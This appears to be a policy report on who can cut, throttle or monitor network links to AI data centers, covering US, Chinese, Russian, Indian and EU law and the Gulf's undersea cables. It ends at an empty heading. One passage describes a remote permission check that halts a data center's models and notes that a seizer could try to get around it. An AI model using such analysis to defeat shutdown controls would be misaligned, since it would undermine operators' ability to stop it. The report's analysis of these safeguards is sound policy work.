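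Microsoft's fiber between Wisconsin and Atlanta carries Microsoft's own data, so Microsoft isn't acting as a common carrier there. The status of leased dark fiber is less clear. In 1994 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's reasons for treating individually negotiated dark fiber contracts as common carriage. The FCC also acknowledges that its current interpretation of section 214 doesn't cover internet-based services.

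The Cable Landing License Act of 1921 requires a license from anyone who lands or operates an undersea cable between the United States and another country, even if the cable carries only the owner's traffic. The act lets the president refuse a license, or revoke one after notice and a hearing, to promote national security. The president delegated this power to the FCC in 1954. In 2025 the FCC adopted a presumption against applicants owned or controlled by a "foreign adversary", which they can overcome only with clear and convincing evidence.

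Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can also block the purchase or use of communications technology from suppliers tied to a foreign adversary. It used this power in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. The order applies whether or not a network is a common carrier, so the department could force an AI company to remove a risky supplier's equipment from a private link.

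### The proposed ban on interconnection with Chinese carriers

A carrier that loses its license can keep some of its connections to other networks. Carr (2026) complained in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that many companies the FCC had acted against still operated, or might operate, in the United States. The revocations also left the companies' affiliates with automatic permission to provide domestic service.

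On 30 April 2026, the FCC proposed to end that permission for everyone on its Covered List, which names equipment and services that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The exclusion would also cover affiliates, which the FCC generally defines by an ownership stake of more than 10%. An excluded company could still apply for individual permission.

In the notice, the FCC also asks whether to require American carriers to stop interconnecting with the excluded companies. The ban could cover those companies' data centers and points of presence (PoPs), the sites where a network keeps equipment to connect with others. The FCC also asks whether to bar its licensees from any dealings in the United States with carriers that were denied an international license or had one revoked. Much of this part of the notice consists of questions, although news reports describe it as a proposed ban.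 TLP's *FCC Publishes Domestic 214 Covered-List-Based Revocation NPRM in Federal Register* (2026) notes that the FCC added some of the questions late, including whether it has the authority and whether it should exempt particular PoPs.

The security case relies on findings from the earlier revocations. China Telecom's American network had misrouted large amounts of traffic, often for months at a time, including some US government traffic. The FCC also found that China Unicom's access gave the Chinese government opportunities to monitor, store, disrupt or misroute American communications. Apart from the misrouting, which can also happen by accident, much of the case concerns what the carriers could do.

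A ban on direct interconnection would remove equipment that could monitor or interrupt traffic at the junction. It would do less to prevent misrouting, because false BGP announcements can reach American routers through carriers in other countries.

Section 201(b) of the Communications Act forbids unreasonable practices by carriers, and the FCC tentatively concludes that interconnecting with a company it excluded on security grounds would be one. But section 251(a) requires telecommunications carriers to interconnect with each other, directly or indirectly. The FCC would resolve the conflict by no longer counting an excluded company as a telecommunications carrier.

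This argument is easier to make for telephone networks than for peering between internet networks, because much of the FCC's authority depends on a service counting as telecommunications. *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, indicates that the current proposal doesn't cover some interconnection agreements but that the final rules could.

China Unicom's American subsidiary objected that the Chinese carriers are the main gateways for traffic between the two countries. It warned that a blanket ban would "fundamentally fracture" part of the global network and hurt American companies with business in China. *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times that cites Reuters, reports that a large American telecoms trade group also objected. China Unicom has an obvious interest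 in the outcome, but its point about gateways is plausible. Russian networks could replace Cogent with other transit providers in 2022, whereas traffic to mainland China normally has to enter through a Chinese state carrier, even if it detours through a third country.

The FCC doesn't know how much disruption a ban would cause. In its notice, the agency asks whether other carriers still interconnect with the listed companies, how many carriers a ban would affect and what it would cost them.

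The FCC had apparently not adopted the ban by early December 2026. On 19 November, in a separate measure against robocalls and spying, it barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). That measure doesn't prohibit the exchange of internet traffic.

### A bill to remove Chinese carriers from data centers

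A congressional investigation found that the state-owned carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom were still present in American networks. The House committee that ran the investigation wants Congress to give the FCC more authority over them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Wants More FCC Oversight of Chinese Firms* (2026).

Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, has introduced the Digital Infrastructure Act of 2026 to close this gap. He argues that the FCC stopped these carriers from selling regulated service but left their connections inside American data centers. His office says a section 214 order is "not a physical eviction order." Harrigan says frontier AI labs and data center owners raised the problem with him.

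A U.S. bill would bar high-risk carriers from owning or operating data centers in the country and from selling cloud services to American customers. The carriers, their affiliates and their American venture partners would face fines of $1 million for each day a violation continues, according to *Banned Chinese Telecoms Still Hold Data Center Footholds, Prompting $1M-A-Day Penalty Bill* (Scott, 2026). Regulators could grant temporary exemptions.

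These terms go beyond section 214 because they don't depend on whether a company sells a regulated telecom service. They may still miss part of the problem Harrigan describes, because a carrier that rents a rack in another company's building neither owns nor operates the data center. Whether the bill would cover that carrier's equipment would depend on how it defines its terms and who counts as a venture partner.

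Harrigan doesn't expect Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027. A member would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Harrigan expects Democratic support. Until a similar bill passes, a data center owner can remove a Chinese carrier's equipment only if the contract allows it.

### Closing or taking over lines in wartime

The strongest American power to disconnect networks comes from section 706 of the Communications Act. Congress extended it from radio to wires in January 1942, weeks after the country entered the Second World War. The president can use it only after proclaiming that a state or threat of war exists, and must consider its use necessary for national security and defense. The president can then suspend the FCC's rules for wire communication, close any facility and have its equipment removed, or put a government department in control of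 it.

The powers over wires are harder to trigger than those over radio, which also apply in other national emergencies. An economic emergency or a natural disaster alone would not let a president close fiber links under this section, but a threat of war would, and the president decides whether one exists.

Section 706 doesn't require a judge's approval. An owner could still sue, but the best-known precedent might not help much. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, mainly because Congress had not authorized it, whereas Section 706 does authorize the government to take over communications lines. A challenger would probably have to show that the order went beyond the section or violated a constitutional right such as free speech. If the government takes over a line, it owes the owner compensation. An owner who disputes the amount receives 75% of it and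 can sue for more.

The powers over wires expire six months after the war or threat ends. The law also lets Congress end them sooner by a resolution that the president can't veto, but this may not work, because the Supreme Court ruled against similar resolutions in 1983.

The section covers "any facility or station for wire communication," and the act defines wire communication to include cables and the equipment that supports them. This part isn't limited to common carriers, so it probably covers private links between sites, though no court has ruled on whether it does. No president is known to have used it to shut down internet traffic.

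When the United States is at war, Section 706 also lets the president order carriers to prioritize communications essential to national defense, which would delay other customers' data on a full link. An AI company that trains models for the military could benefit from such an order, while a public chatbot would probably lose bandwidth.

### Wiretaps and private networks

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to design their networks so that they can isolate a customer's communications and hand them over when the law requires it. The Salt Typhoon hackers broke into the wiretap systems that carriers built to comply. In 2005 the FCC extended the requirement to companies that provide broadband internet access over their own lines, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. A court can fine a company up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply.

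CALEA exempts equipment that carries traffic for private networks, so an AI company doesn't have to build wiretap access into its own inter-site link. But a federal judge who finds probable cause of certain crimes can still authorize a wiretap on that link and require a communications provider, landlord or "other person" to assist.

CALEA requires a carrier to decrypt a customer's data only if the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt it. If a company buys encryption as part of a lit service, the government may therefore be able to read the company's data without asking the company.

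### Section 702 surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of non-Americans abroad with the help of companies in the United States. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching the data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules for up to a year, but the agencies choose the individual targets. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

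In April 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that the government can compel under FISA Section 702. The law already covered telecoms carriers, cloud services and other communications providers with access to customers' messages. It now also covers any other service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists the exceptions as homes, community facilities, restaurants and places of public accommodation, such as hotels.

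The New York Times reported at the time that the change responded to a secret court ruling against the government over a data center for cloud computing. Under the wider definition, a company that only rents out space for servers or runs the huts along a fiber route could plausibly qualify too. The Justice Department told Congress that it would apply the definition only to the type of provider in the court case, but the law doesn't include that limit. Goitein of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, testified that the government could now compel "a dizzying range" of companies (2026).

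The wider definition matters less for an AI company that stores conversations in a form it can read. The company probably already qualifies as a provider of computing services, so the government can order it to hand over a foreign target's chats instead of tapping its fiber. End-to-end encryption prevents this in some messaging apps, but a standard chatbot has to read the text to answer it. Section 702 is poorly suited to copying an entire training run, because gradients aren't communications to or from a target. It also doesn't give the government power to cut or slow a link.

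Congress has set an expiry date each time it has passed or renewed section 702. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues because the surveillance court had reportedly approved the rules for another year in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders to companies stay in force until they expire. A company can challenge an order before the court, which can enforce it and hold the company in contempt. In 2008 the court enforced an order issued under an earlier surveillance law after that law had expired.

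The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to renew the program through the annual defense bill before a Democratic majority, which would probably reform it, takes over. Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign government or group, or an agent of one.

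Much of the debate concerns a proposal to require a warrant before agencies search the collected data for Americans' communications. This requirement would give little protection to an AI company's foreign users. The end of section 702 also would not stop American agencies from collecting data abroad, as they did when they copied traffic between Google's data centers.

### Powers in China, Russia, India and the EU

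China's government has broader powers over private networks than the American government has in peacetime. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council (China's cabinet) can approve temporary limits on communications in a particular area to protect national security or public order, and the law doesn't require court approval. The law also requires "network operators" to help the police and security services. That term covers the owners and managers of networks as well as companies that sell service, so the operator of a private link between sites isn't clearly exempt. China's telecommunications regulations also require international traffic to pass through government-approved gateways.

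Russia's Law on Communications lets Roskomnadzor take central control of the public network, without a judge's prior approval, when it sees a threat to the network's stability, security or integrity. Amendments passed in 2019 require access providers to install the state's filtering equipment. Some duties also apply to companies that run networks for their own use and have an autonomous system number, and owners of cross-border lines must report what they use them for. A 2016 law requires carriers to store the content of communications for up to six months. Security agencies can have a customer's service suspended by issuing a written decision.

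India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 allows the central government or a state government to suspend telecom services or intercept messages in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. The government must also give written reasons based on grounds such as national security or public order. It can demand messages "in intelligible format" and take temporary possession of a network. Under rules issued in 2024, a suspension order can last at most 15 days, and a committee of officials must review it within five days. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that the government must publish suspension orders so people can challenge them in court, and can't suspend services indefinitely. The act defines telecommunications broadly enough that it could cover a private link, especially one that a licensed carrier supplies.

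The European Union has no general power to shut down a network, and its member states keep most powers over policing and national security. It can order blocking through sanctions. In March 2022 it banned the distribution of the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik, including by internet access providers, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel that July. EU judges have been stricter about surveillance. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that a member state can require carriers to keep everyone's traffic data only when it faces a serious threat to national security, for a limited time, and if a court or independent body can review the order.

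EU rules limit governments more than Chinese and Russian rules do, but a court reviewing an order after it takes effect may not help an AI company much, because a shutdown could end in two weeks while the case takes months.

### What stops a carrier from throttling an AI service on its own?

No federal rule specifically bars American access providers from blocking or slowing a lawful AI service. The FCC's 2024 net neutrality rules would have done so, but the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck them down on 2 January 2025. The court held that broadband access is an "information service" under the Communications Act, so the FCC can't impose a common carrier's duties on it. The same reasoning could weaken the FCC's claim to authority over internet interconnection with Chinese carriers.

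Some states have their own rules. A 2018 California law bars access providers from blocking or degrading lawful internet traffic, except for reasonable network management. It also bars them from charging websites for access to the providers' customers and from using interconnection agreements to evade the law's other rules. In 2022, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law. An access provider that wanted to slow ChatGPT would therefore face a legal risk in California that it might not face in a state without such a law.

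Other American laws offer partial protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a provider that promises not to throttle and then does. Antitrust law may apply if a carrier with market power slows traffic for a rival of its own AI service, but the Supreme Court has interpreted the duty to deal with rivals narrowly. Such cases take years, and a new AI company may not be able to wait that long.

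The EU's Open Internet Regulation of 2015 gives users clearer protection by banning access providers from blocking or slowing particular services. A provider can manage traffic for technical reasons but not commercial ones, so it couldn't slow one chatbot because a competitor had paid it to, or because the chatbot's owner had refused to pay. The rules apply less clearly to interconnection between networks, so a provider may be able to slow a service in a similar way by leaving its link to another network too small for the traffic. The complaint against Deutsche Telekom in Germany could help establish whether that is legal.

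None of these net neutrality rules protects a dedicated inter-site link, because they cover internet access sold to the public. The main protection for such a link is its contract, which can guarantee bandwidth, restrict the carrier's grounds for disconnection and set compensation high enough to discourage a deliberate slowdown. FiberLight's published terms do little of this. A large buyer can negotiate stronger terms, but contracts commonly excuse a carrier that disconnects a line on government orders.

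## How exposed are AI data centers that depend on cross-border and undersea cables?

A model can run in one country, belong to a company in a second and answer users in a third. Users in the host country can reach it over domestic lines, but requests from abroad must cross at least one border, as must the owner's instructions if its staff work in another country. States that have no stake in the data center, or that have a reason to harm it, may control the gateways, undersea cables and landing stations along these routes.

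The large AI campuses in the Gulf depend on cross-border and undersea cables. The biggest is a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA and Cisco.

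Iran fired missiles and drones at the UAE during the 2026 war, and the UAE government is now changing its AI data center plan. The first phase will go ahead, but the rest will probably be spread over several sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). One missile could then destroy less of the project, but any training run that used several sites would need links between them. The state-owned carriers, e& and du, would be well placed to supply those links.

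### The routes out of Abu Dhabi

Nobody appears to have published which cables will carry the Stargate UAE campus's traffic. Al Majalla's *US-Iran war threatens the world's digital arteries* lists five as essential to it and other AI projects in the Gulf. Three of them (Fibre in Gulf, SEA-ME-WE 6 and the Gulf section of 2Africa) were still under construction in November 2026.

*Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) explains that most of the UAE's existing cables land at Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman, so they don't need to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Traffic from Abu Dhabi first crosses the country by land. According to Telecom Review, the AAE-1 cable runs from Fujairah east to Singapore and Hong Kong and west to Greece, Italy and France. The Europe India Gateway cable also lands in Oman, Djibouti, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Libya on its way to Britain. Semafor's *Gulf expands data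 connectivity with new subsea cable system* (2026) reports that the Meta-backed 2Africa cable lands at Kalba, just south of Fujairah, and connects to a data center run by e&.

The undersea routes from the UAE to Europe and Asia start on the same short stretch of coast. Most traffic between the UAE and Europe depends on the Red Sea and Egypt, while traffic to Asia crosses the Indian Ocean.

| Corridor that fails | What the UAE would still have | Likely effect on Abu Dhabi's traffic |
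|---|---|---|
| Strait of Hormuz | Cables at Fujairah and Kalba, land links | Small |
| Red Sea | Cables to Asia, land links | Long detours to Europe |
| Gulf of Oman near Fujairah | Land links to Saudi Arabia and Oman, any cables that land elsewhere | Severe |

No public figure shows how many terabits per second would remain in each case. Cable owners keep their routes and faults confidential, and customers who lose one cable all compete for capacity on the others. Mauldin warns that the land links may not be able to carry all the traffic if the undersea cables fail.

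Published estimates of the traffic in these corridors don't settle the question either, because they measure different things and because a corridor with a small share of the world's traffic can still carry most of one country's. Mauldin's employer, TeleGeography, puts the Strait of Hormuz at less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth and the Red Sea at about 3% of global demand. Steptoe, a law firm, says 17% of global data traffic passes through the strait at the Red Sea's southern end. Cochrane (2026), in *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet*, gives about 30% for the whole route to the Gulf through Egypt and the Red Sea.

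The Strait of Hormuz matters more to Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar. Mauldin describes land connections from all three to Saudi Arabia, so Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) overstates the risk when it claims that they and Iraq depend entirely on cables beneath the strait. Sources also disagree about whose waters the cables cross, which affects who has to approve a repair. Mauldin writes that the owners laid all of them on the Omani side, while Steptoe says two run through Iranian waters. Both could be partly right, because one of the two, Gulf Bridge International, has a branch to Iran.

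### What the Red Sea cuts did to Microsoft's cloud

On 6 September 2025, four cable systems broke in the Red Sea. Microsoft reported delays from 05:45 UTC for Azure cloud traffic through the Middle East, and rerouted it. Hicks's measurements in *Diving Into the Red Sea Cable Cuts & More Outage News* show that long-distance traffic, such as from Amazon's cloud to Europe, took 100 to 200 milliseconds longer but lost almost no packets. Traffic that normally passed through Jeddah, near the damage, was disrupted more. Riyadh's connections lost packets because they reach the undersea cables at Jeddah, and customers in Dubai had trouble reaching India by that route.

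Microsoft said the next day that it had resolved the problem, according to The Maritime Executive (2025), though the cables were still broken. Repairs to three of them took five months, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026.

News reports focused on Microsoft because it had told its customers about the delays. Kentik measures delays between the data centers of the large cloud companies, and in its podcast (Kentik, 2025), Madory said the cuts had slowed traffic for all of these companies. They have many backup routes, but they use the same undersea cables as everyone else.

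Nobody seems to have measured the effect on AI services separately. An extra 200 milliseconds would hardly bother a chatbot user, but the delay would add up over an agent's successive calls. A training run with five-second steps would lose about 4% of its speed if each step needed one round trip that was slower by the same amount. Lost packets and reduced bandwidth could slow training much more, especially on a route through Jeddah.

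A ship probably dragged its anchor across the cables, according to an early analysis by the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an industry body. Fortune (2025) reports that the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen's Red Sea coast, denied involvement. They played a clearer role in an earlier case in 2024, when they attacked a cargo ship, the Rubymar, and its crew abandoned it. The drifting ship dragged its anchor for two weeks and cut three cables, which took six months to repair. The Houthis apparently didn't intend to damage the cables.

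Two cables broke in the Baltic Sea in November 2024. Operators rerouted the traffic without interrupting service and repaired both cables within two weeks, according to *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC). The ICPC gives no figure for added delay and doesn't investigate whether damage is deliberate. Repairs in the Red Sea took longer, largely because companies and governments first had to work out whether ships could safely and legally enter the area.

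### Accident, sabotage and state order

Undersea cables break about 150 to 200 times a year worldwide. Fishing and anchors cause 70 to 80% of the faults, and the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC) puts deliberate damage, including theft and vandalism, below 1%. The ICPC holds no data on sabotage by states but believes there has been no verified case since the Second World War. The true number of deliberate breaks could be higher, because many incidents remain unexplained and a captain who drags an anchor on purpose can call it an accident.

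States have cut cables in wartime. In 1914 British forces cut Germany's cables, which forced German messages onto networks that Britain controlled. A cut can therefore also help an attacker monitor traffic, if the traffic moves to a route the attacker can watch.

Accusations of sabotage are more common than proof of it. Syria's state-owned telecoms company blamed sabotage when damage to a cable between Tartus and Alexandria severely disrupted the country's internet, according to Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*. The company's statement alone doesn't establish who did it or why.

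A state that controls a gateway can stop traffic without damaging a cable. On 19 August 2025, China's filtering system cut off encrypted web connections to the rest of the world for 74 minutes. Hicks found that connections from China to Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds failed within milliseconds, though other kinds of traffic still worked. The cause is unknown and could have been a mistake rather than an order.

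### Threats to the Gulf's cables in 2026

In the Gulf, data centers have so far proved more exposed than undersea cables. In March, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged infrastructure near a third in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. Cochrane reported in May that no cable in the Strait of Hormuz had been damaged, and no damage appears to have been reported between then and early December.

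The war also stopped construction of the Gulf section of 2Africa. Alcatel Submarine Networks suspended work because it considered the area unsafe, and its cable-laying ship was stranded in the Saudi port of Dammam, according to Total Telecom.

In October, a commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said Iran could target seven cables under the strait if its own infrastructure were attacked. Two security officials told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to cut cables if the war resumed, and one said Iran would also try to prevent repairs (The Straits Times, *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*, 2026). The officials gave few details. An analyst at the Middle East Institute thinks Iran makes these threats to deter an attack by making Gulf governments and American companies fear for their investments.

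That same month, four ships linked to Iran behaved suspiciously above cables in the Gulf of Oman. A fishing boat stayed over Europe India Gateway and a second cable for five days, while a tanker circled above 2Africa for four hours and switched off its tracking system the next day. Windward, the Israeli company that tracked the ships, says their behavior is consistent with mapping the cables or planting explosives. But three of the ships were tankers under American sanctions, and such tankers often hide their movements for other reasons. The evidence shows unusual interest in the cables but not an attack. The location is still a concern for Abu Dhabi because some of the cables there serve Fujairah and Kalba.

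If Iran dragged an anchor through the strait, it could damage its own connections because the cables lie close together. Mike Constable, a cable consultant quoted in Scientific American's *Iran’s cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet*, considers landing stations easier targets. Drones can reach them, and destroying a station in another country would not necessarily affect Iran's traffic.

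### Which other routes could carry the traffic?

The table compares four possible substitutes. It uses the earlier figure of 176 kb/s for a streamed text reply and gives the time to send one full set of gradients, excluding propagation delay. The larger model is the one in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example.

| Substitute link | Bandwidth | Text replies at once | Gradients, 1 trillion parameters | Gradients, 72 trillion parameters |
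|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fiber pair on Al Khaleej, a planned Gulf cable | 12.6 Tb/s | 72 million | 1.3 s | 91 s |
| One fiber pair on Fibre in Gulf, as planned | 30 Tb/s | 170 million | 0.5 s | 38 s |
| All of Aurora, Meta's planned Atlantic cable | 497 Tb/s | 2.8 billion | 0.03 s | 2.3 s |
| One large Starlink ground station | 10 Gb/s | 57,000 | 27 minutes | 32 hours |

**Other undersea cables** can carry text and voice traffic even if an AI company gets only a small part of one fiber pair. Ordinary synchronous training of a trillion-parameter model would need most of a pair, which few operators are likely to have free after several cables fail. Low-communication training is more realistic because it needs only about 33 Gb/s for a model of that size.

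As on land, undersea cables that look separate on paper can fail together, according to Ponraj's *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down*. Oman is adding 12 cables, according to TradeArabia's *Oman boosts global connectivity with 12 additional subsea cables*. The new cables would protect the UAE best if they landed far from Fujairah and the UAE had enough land fiber to reach them.

**Land routes** could carry traffic around both straits, but most of the new ones are unfinished, and several still pass through one of the dangerous areas. Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf’s AI boom is driving the race*, describes four projects:

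- *Fibre in Gulf* would connect Oman to Iraq under the sea, with land fiber on to Turkey and Europe. It would avoid the Red Sea but pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which the cable-laying ships can't currently enter. The planned total is 720 Tb/s, by late 2027.
- *SONIC* would run 1,931 km over land between Oman and Jeddah, with completion due in early 2027. It would avoid Hormuz and the Red Sea's southern entrance. But it ends near the site of the September 2025 cuts, and traffic to Europe would still have to continue north.
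- *SilkLink* would cross Syria to the Mediterranean at Tartus, where the cable that Syria says was sabotaged also lands.
- *WorldLink* would run under the Gulf from the UAE to Iraq, then over land to Turkey, in phases over five years.

Of these routes, only Fibre in Gulf has a published capacity. Any of them could probably carry user requests. For synchronous training between the Gulf and Europe, an AI company would need to reserve whole fiber pairs in advance and have a second route ready. Shorter land links suit training better, since sites within the UAE could use cables with far more fiber strands than an undersea cable has.

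**Cables owned by Google or Meta** give their owners priority over the capacity. An owner using all of a cable like Aurora could train the 72-trillion-parameter model across an ocean. Exchanges would take about 2.3 seconds in a step that takes 4.8 seconds to compute. Such a cable could also carry more text traffic than any current service is likely to need. Mauldin estimates that content and cloud companies, a group that includes AI developers, used 75% of all international capacity in 2025.

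But companies that own their cables are still exposed to conflict at sea. Houthi attacks have effectively halted cable construction in the Red Sea since 2024, including work for Google and Meta. A private network can also run short of capacity. On 4 September 2025, fiber faults in Bulgaria left Google's site in Sofia without enough bandwidth, and Google services failed across parts of southeastern Europe for about an hour. Automatic rerouting wasn't enough, so engineers moved the traffic by hand.

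**Satellites** can keep a small text service and the owner's remote controls working. In 2023 SpaceX advertised a Starlink ground station for whole communities, with up to 10 Gb/s in each direction. A service with a million simultaneous readers would need about 18 of these stations. A speed of 10 Gb/s is too slow for ordinary synchronous training of a large model. Low-communication training of a trillion-parameter model would need either four stations that could sustain their full speed or longer gaps between data exchanges. Satellite links avoid the seabed, but the ground stations still need a site, electricity and normally the host state's permission.

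### Who gains leverage from geography?

Egypt has an unusually strong position among transit states because over 90% of data traffic between Europe and Asia passes through it and the nearby cable corridors, according to research that Hancock cites. Oman is becoming more important with its new cables, and Iraq, Syria and Turkey would too, to some degree, if the land routes open. A transit state can refuse permits, charge fees or order a landing station to disconnect. Its leverage falls as traffic moves to routes that avoid it, so a state that wants to profit from transit has a reason to be reliable.

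Iran tried to gain a similar position without owning the main cables. In May, Iranian officials and state-linked media proposed charging fees for cables under the Strait of Hormuz and putting Iran in control of their maintenance. Controlling repairs would let Iran prolong an outage that someone else had caused. It would also give Iranian crews access to the cables, though they would still struggle to read encrypted traffic.

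Landing-station operators can disconnect a cable in minutes by switching off equipment on shore. They can also copy its signals or refuse to connect a rival to it. In the UAE, du has the country's only landing for the planned Gulf extension of the PEACE cable. Du and one other state-owned carrier also dominate the domestic network, so a foreign AI company that buys capacity on several cables there may still depend on one government.

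Repair companies affect how long a broken cable stays out of service. About 60 ships lay and repair the world's undersea cables, and fewer than 20 of them do only repairs. The UAE-based company e-Marine, which handles repairs in the Gulf, had five ships in March 2026, but only one was inside the Gulf. A repair ship is an easy target because it has to stay in one place for days. If the Strait of Hormuz were closed and the ship inside the Gulf were damaged, no other could easily replace it. Even in peacetime, a permit to enter a country's waters can take a month or more.

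The host state has the strongest position because it can reach the data center itself. G42's controlling owner, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. If the government cut the data center's international connections, the foreign owner could no longer send commands, see what the chips were doing or lock out local users. The chips would keep running as long as they had power and cooling, and people on site could use any model already loaded. Stargate UAE is meant to be large enough to serve every government agency and commercial institution in the country, so it could remain useful without foreign customers.

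An owner can prepare for this by making the software stop unless it receives regular permission from abroad. The permission is a tiny message, which could travel by satellite if the cables failed. The owner has to choose how long each permission lasts. If it expires after an hour, the owner can stop the site quickly, but so can anyone who blocks the message for an hour. If it lasts a month, the site can survive most outages, but whoever seizes it has up to a month to use the model or look for a way around the check.

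## Who could use network control to gain or resist power, and at what cost?

A host state can cut a data center's foreign connections and keep using the chips inside, but a state or company elsewhere along the cable can only cut the connection. The best-known theory of power over networks deals with states and companies elsewhere along the cable. Two political scientists developed it for banks and the internet before ChatGPT existed.

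### The theory of weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks come to depend on a few hubs because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can also deny others its use, which they call the chokepoint effect.

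One example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT found it hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, banned payment messaging services for Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Getting the ban lifted became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear talks.

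The theory predicts this kind of power only when users find the hubs very hard to avoid and the state has physical or legal authority over them, along with the laws and agencies to use it. If the hubs lie in several countries, their governments have to act together. Farrell and Newman found that the United States met the conditions for monitoring internet traffic but not for blocking it. It had few legal means to make technology companies cut others off, and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests.

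Daniel Drezner, who edited a book on the theory with Farrell and Newman, accepts that the power it describes is real but doubts how far it reaches (*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, 2020). Russia got uneven results from its control of gas pipelines. China withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, apparently with success, but this weakened its ability to coerce anyone in the long run. American sanctions unintentionally threatened to bankrupt the Russian company Rusal and the Chinese company ZTE. Drezner also complains that commentators now exaggerate threats by calling almost anything "weaponized."

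An older objection comes from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected dependence to run both ways and new connections to fill the gaps between hubs over time. Farrell and Newman reply that existing networks tend to reinforce themselves, but they agree that a state that uses its position too freely drives others to build alternatives. Before the First World War, for example, Germany tried to develop wireless technology because Britain dominated the undersea cables.

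### Does AI traffic meet the conditions?

Requests to a hosted model are easiest to monitor or block at the AI company's end, because a user can change carriers but every request to ChatGPT has to reach OpenAI's systems. American companies run ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Cloudflare, so the United States has authority over these hubs, and Section 702 gives it a way to watch foreign users. Cutting off users also looks more practical than it did in 2019, since American providers have done so in Russia and Iran, apparently because of company rules and sanctions. AI companies are still weaker chokepoints than SWIFT, because a ChatGPT user can switch to a Chinese model or run an open-weight one, while a bank without SWIFT had almost no comparable service to turn to.

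Intermediate carriers mostly have little control over text traffic, because another carrier can usually take it over. A national gateway is much harder to avoid, but it mainly controls domestic users' connections, so it gives a government more power over its own population than over other states. Egypt is an exception because so much foreign traffic crosses its territory.

Inter-site links hardly fit the theory. Each one joins two points, and nobody leases one because other people use it. A carrier's power over such a link is closer to what Farrell and Newman call bilateral dependence, in which a buyer has no other supplier. This dependence can still be severe, since replacing petabits per second of capacity could take more than a year. Drezner expects power to last longer in networks that need huge fixed investments, because new technology is less likely to displace them. Fiber routes need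 such investments, but training methods that require less communication between sites could weaken the route owners' power, at least over training runs smaller than the largest.

### Denial without command

Whoever controls a cluster's network connection can block, delay and observe its traffic, but that doesn't let them run the cluster. Starting a training run or giving a model orders requires working accounts and keys, and people on site who keep the machines running. A carrier can't forge an encrypted command without the keys. A CDN company that decrypts traffic has more influence because it could alter users' requests or the replies, but that doesn't give it control over the software that runs the cluster.

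A carrier might try to make a cluster's operators obey it by threatening to cut their connection. The threat works only if they would lose more from the cut than from obeying. A public chatbot can't serve its customers while it is offline, but a single campus in the middle of a training run would lose little, as would a military site whose users all work on site.

The number of routes matters too, because someone who wants to isolate a cluster has to close all of them, while its operator needs only one. If each of n carriers would refuse service with probability p, and they decide independently, then

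chance that all refuse = pⁿ.

If each carrier independently has an 80% chance of cutting off a cluster, a cluster with five carriers has a 33% chance of losing its connection entirely, compared with 80% for a cluster with one. Having several carriers therefore protects an honest company from a hostile carrier, but it would equally protect someone who had seized the cluster from carriers that wanted to stop them. Most of this protection disappears if the carriers coordinate or all receive the same government order.

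### One owner's decisions: Starlink in Ukraine

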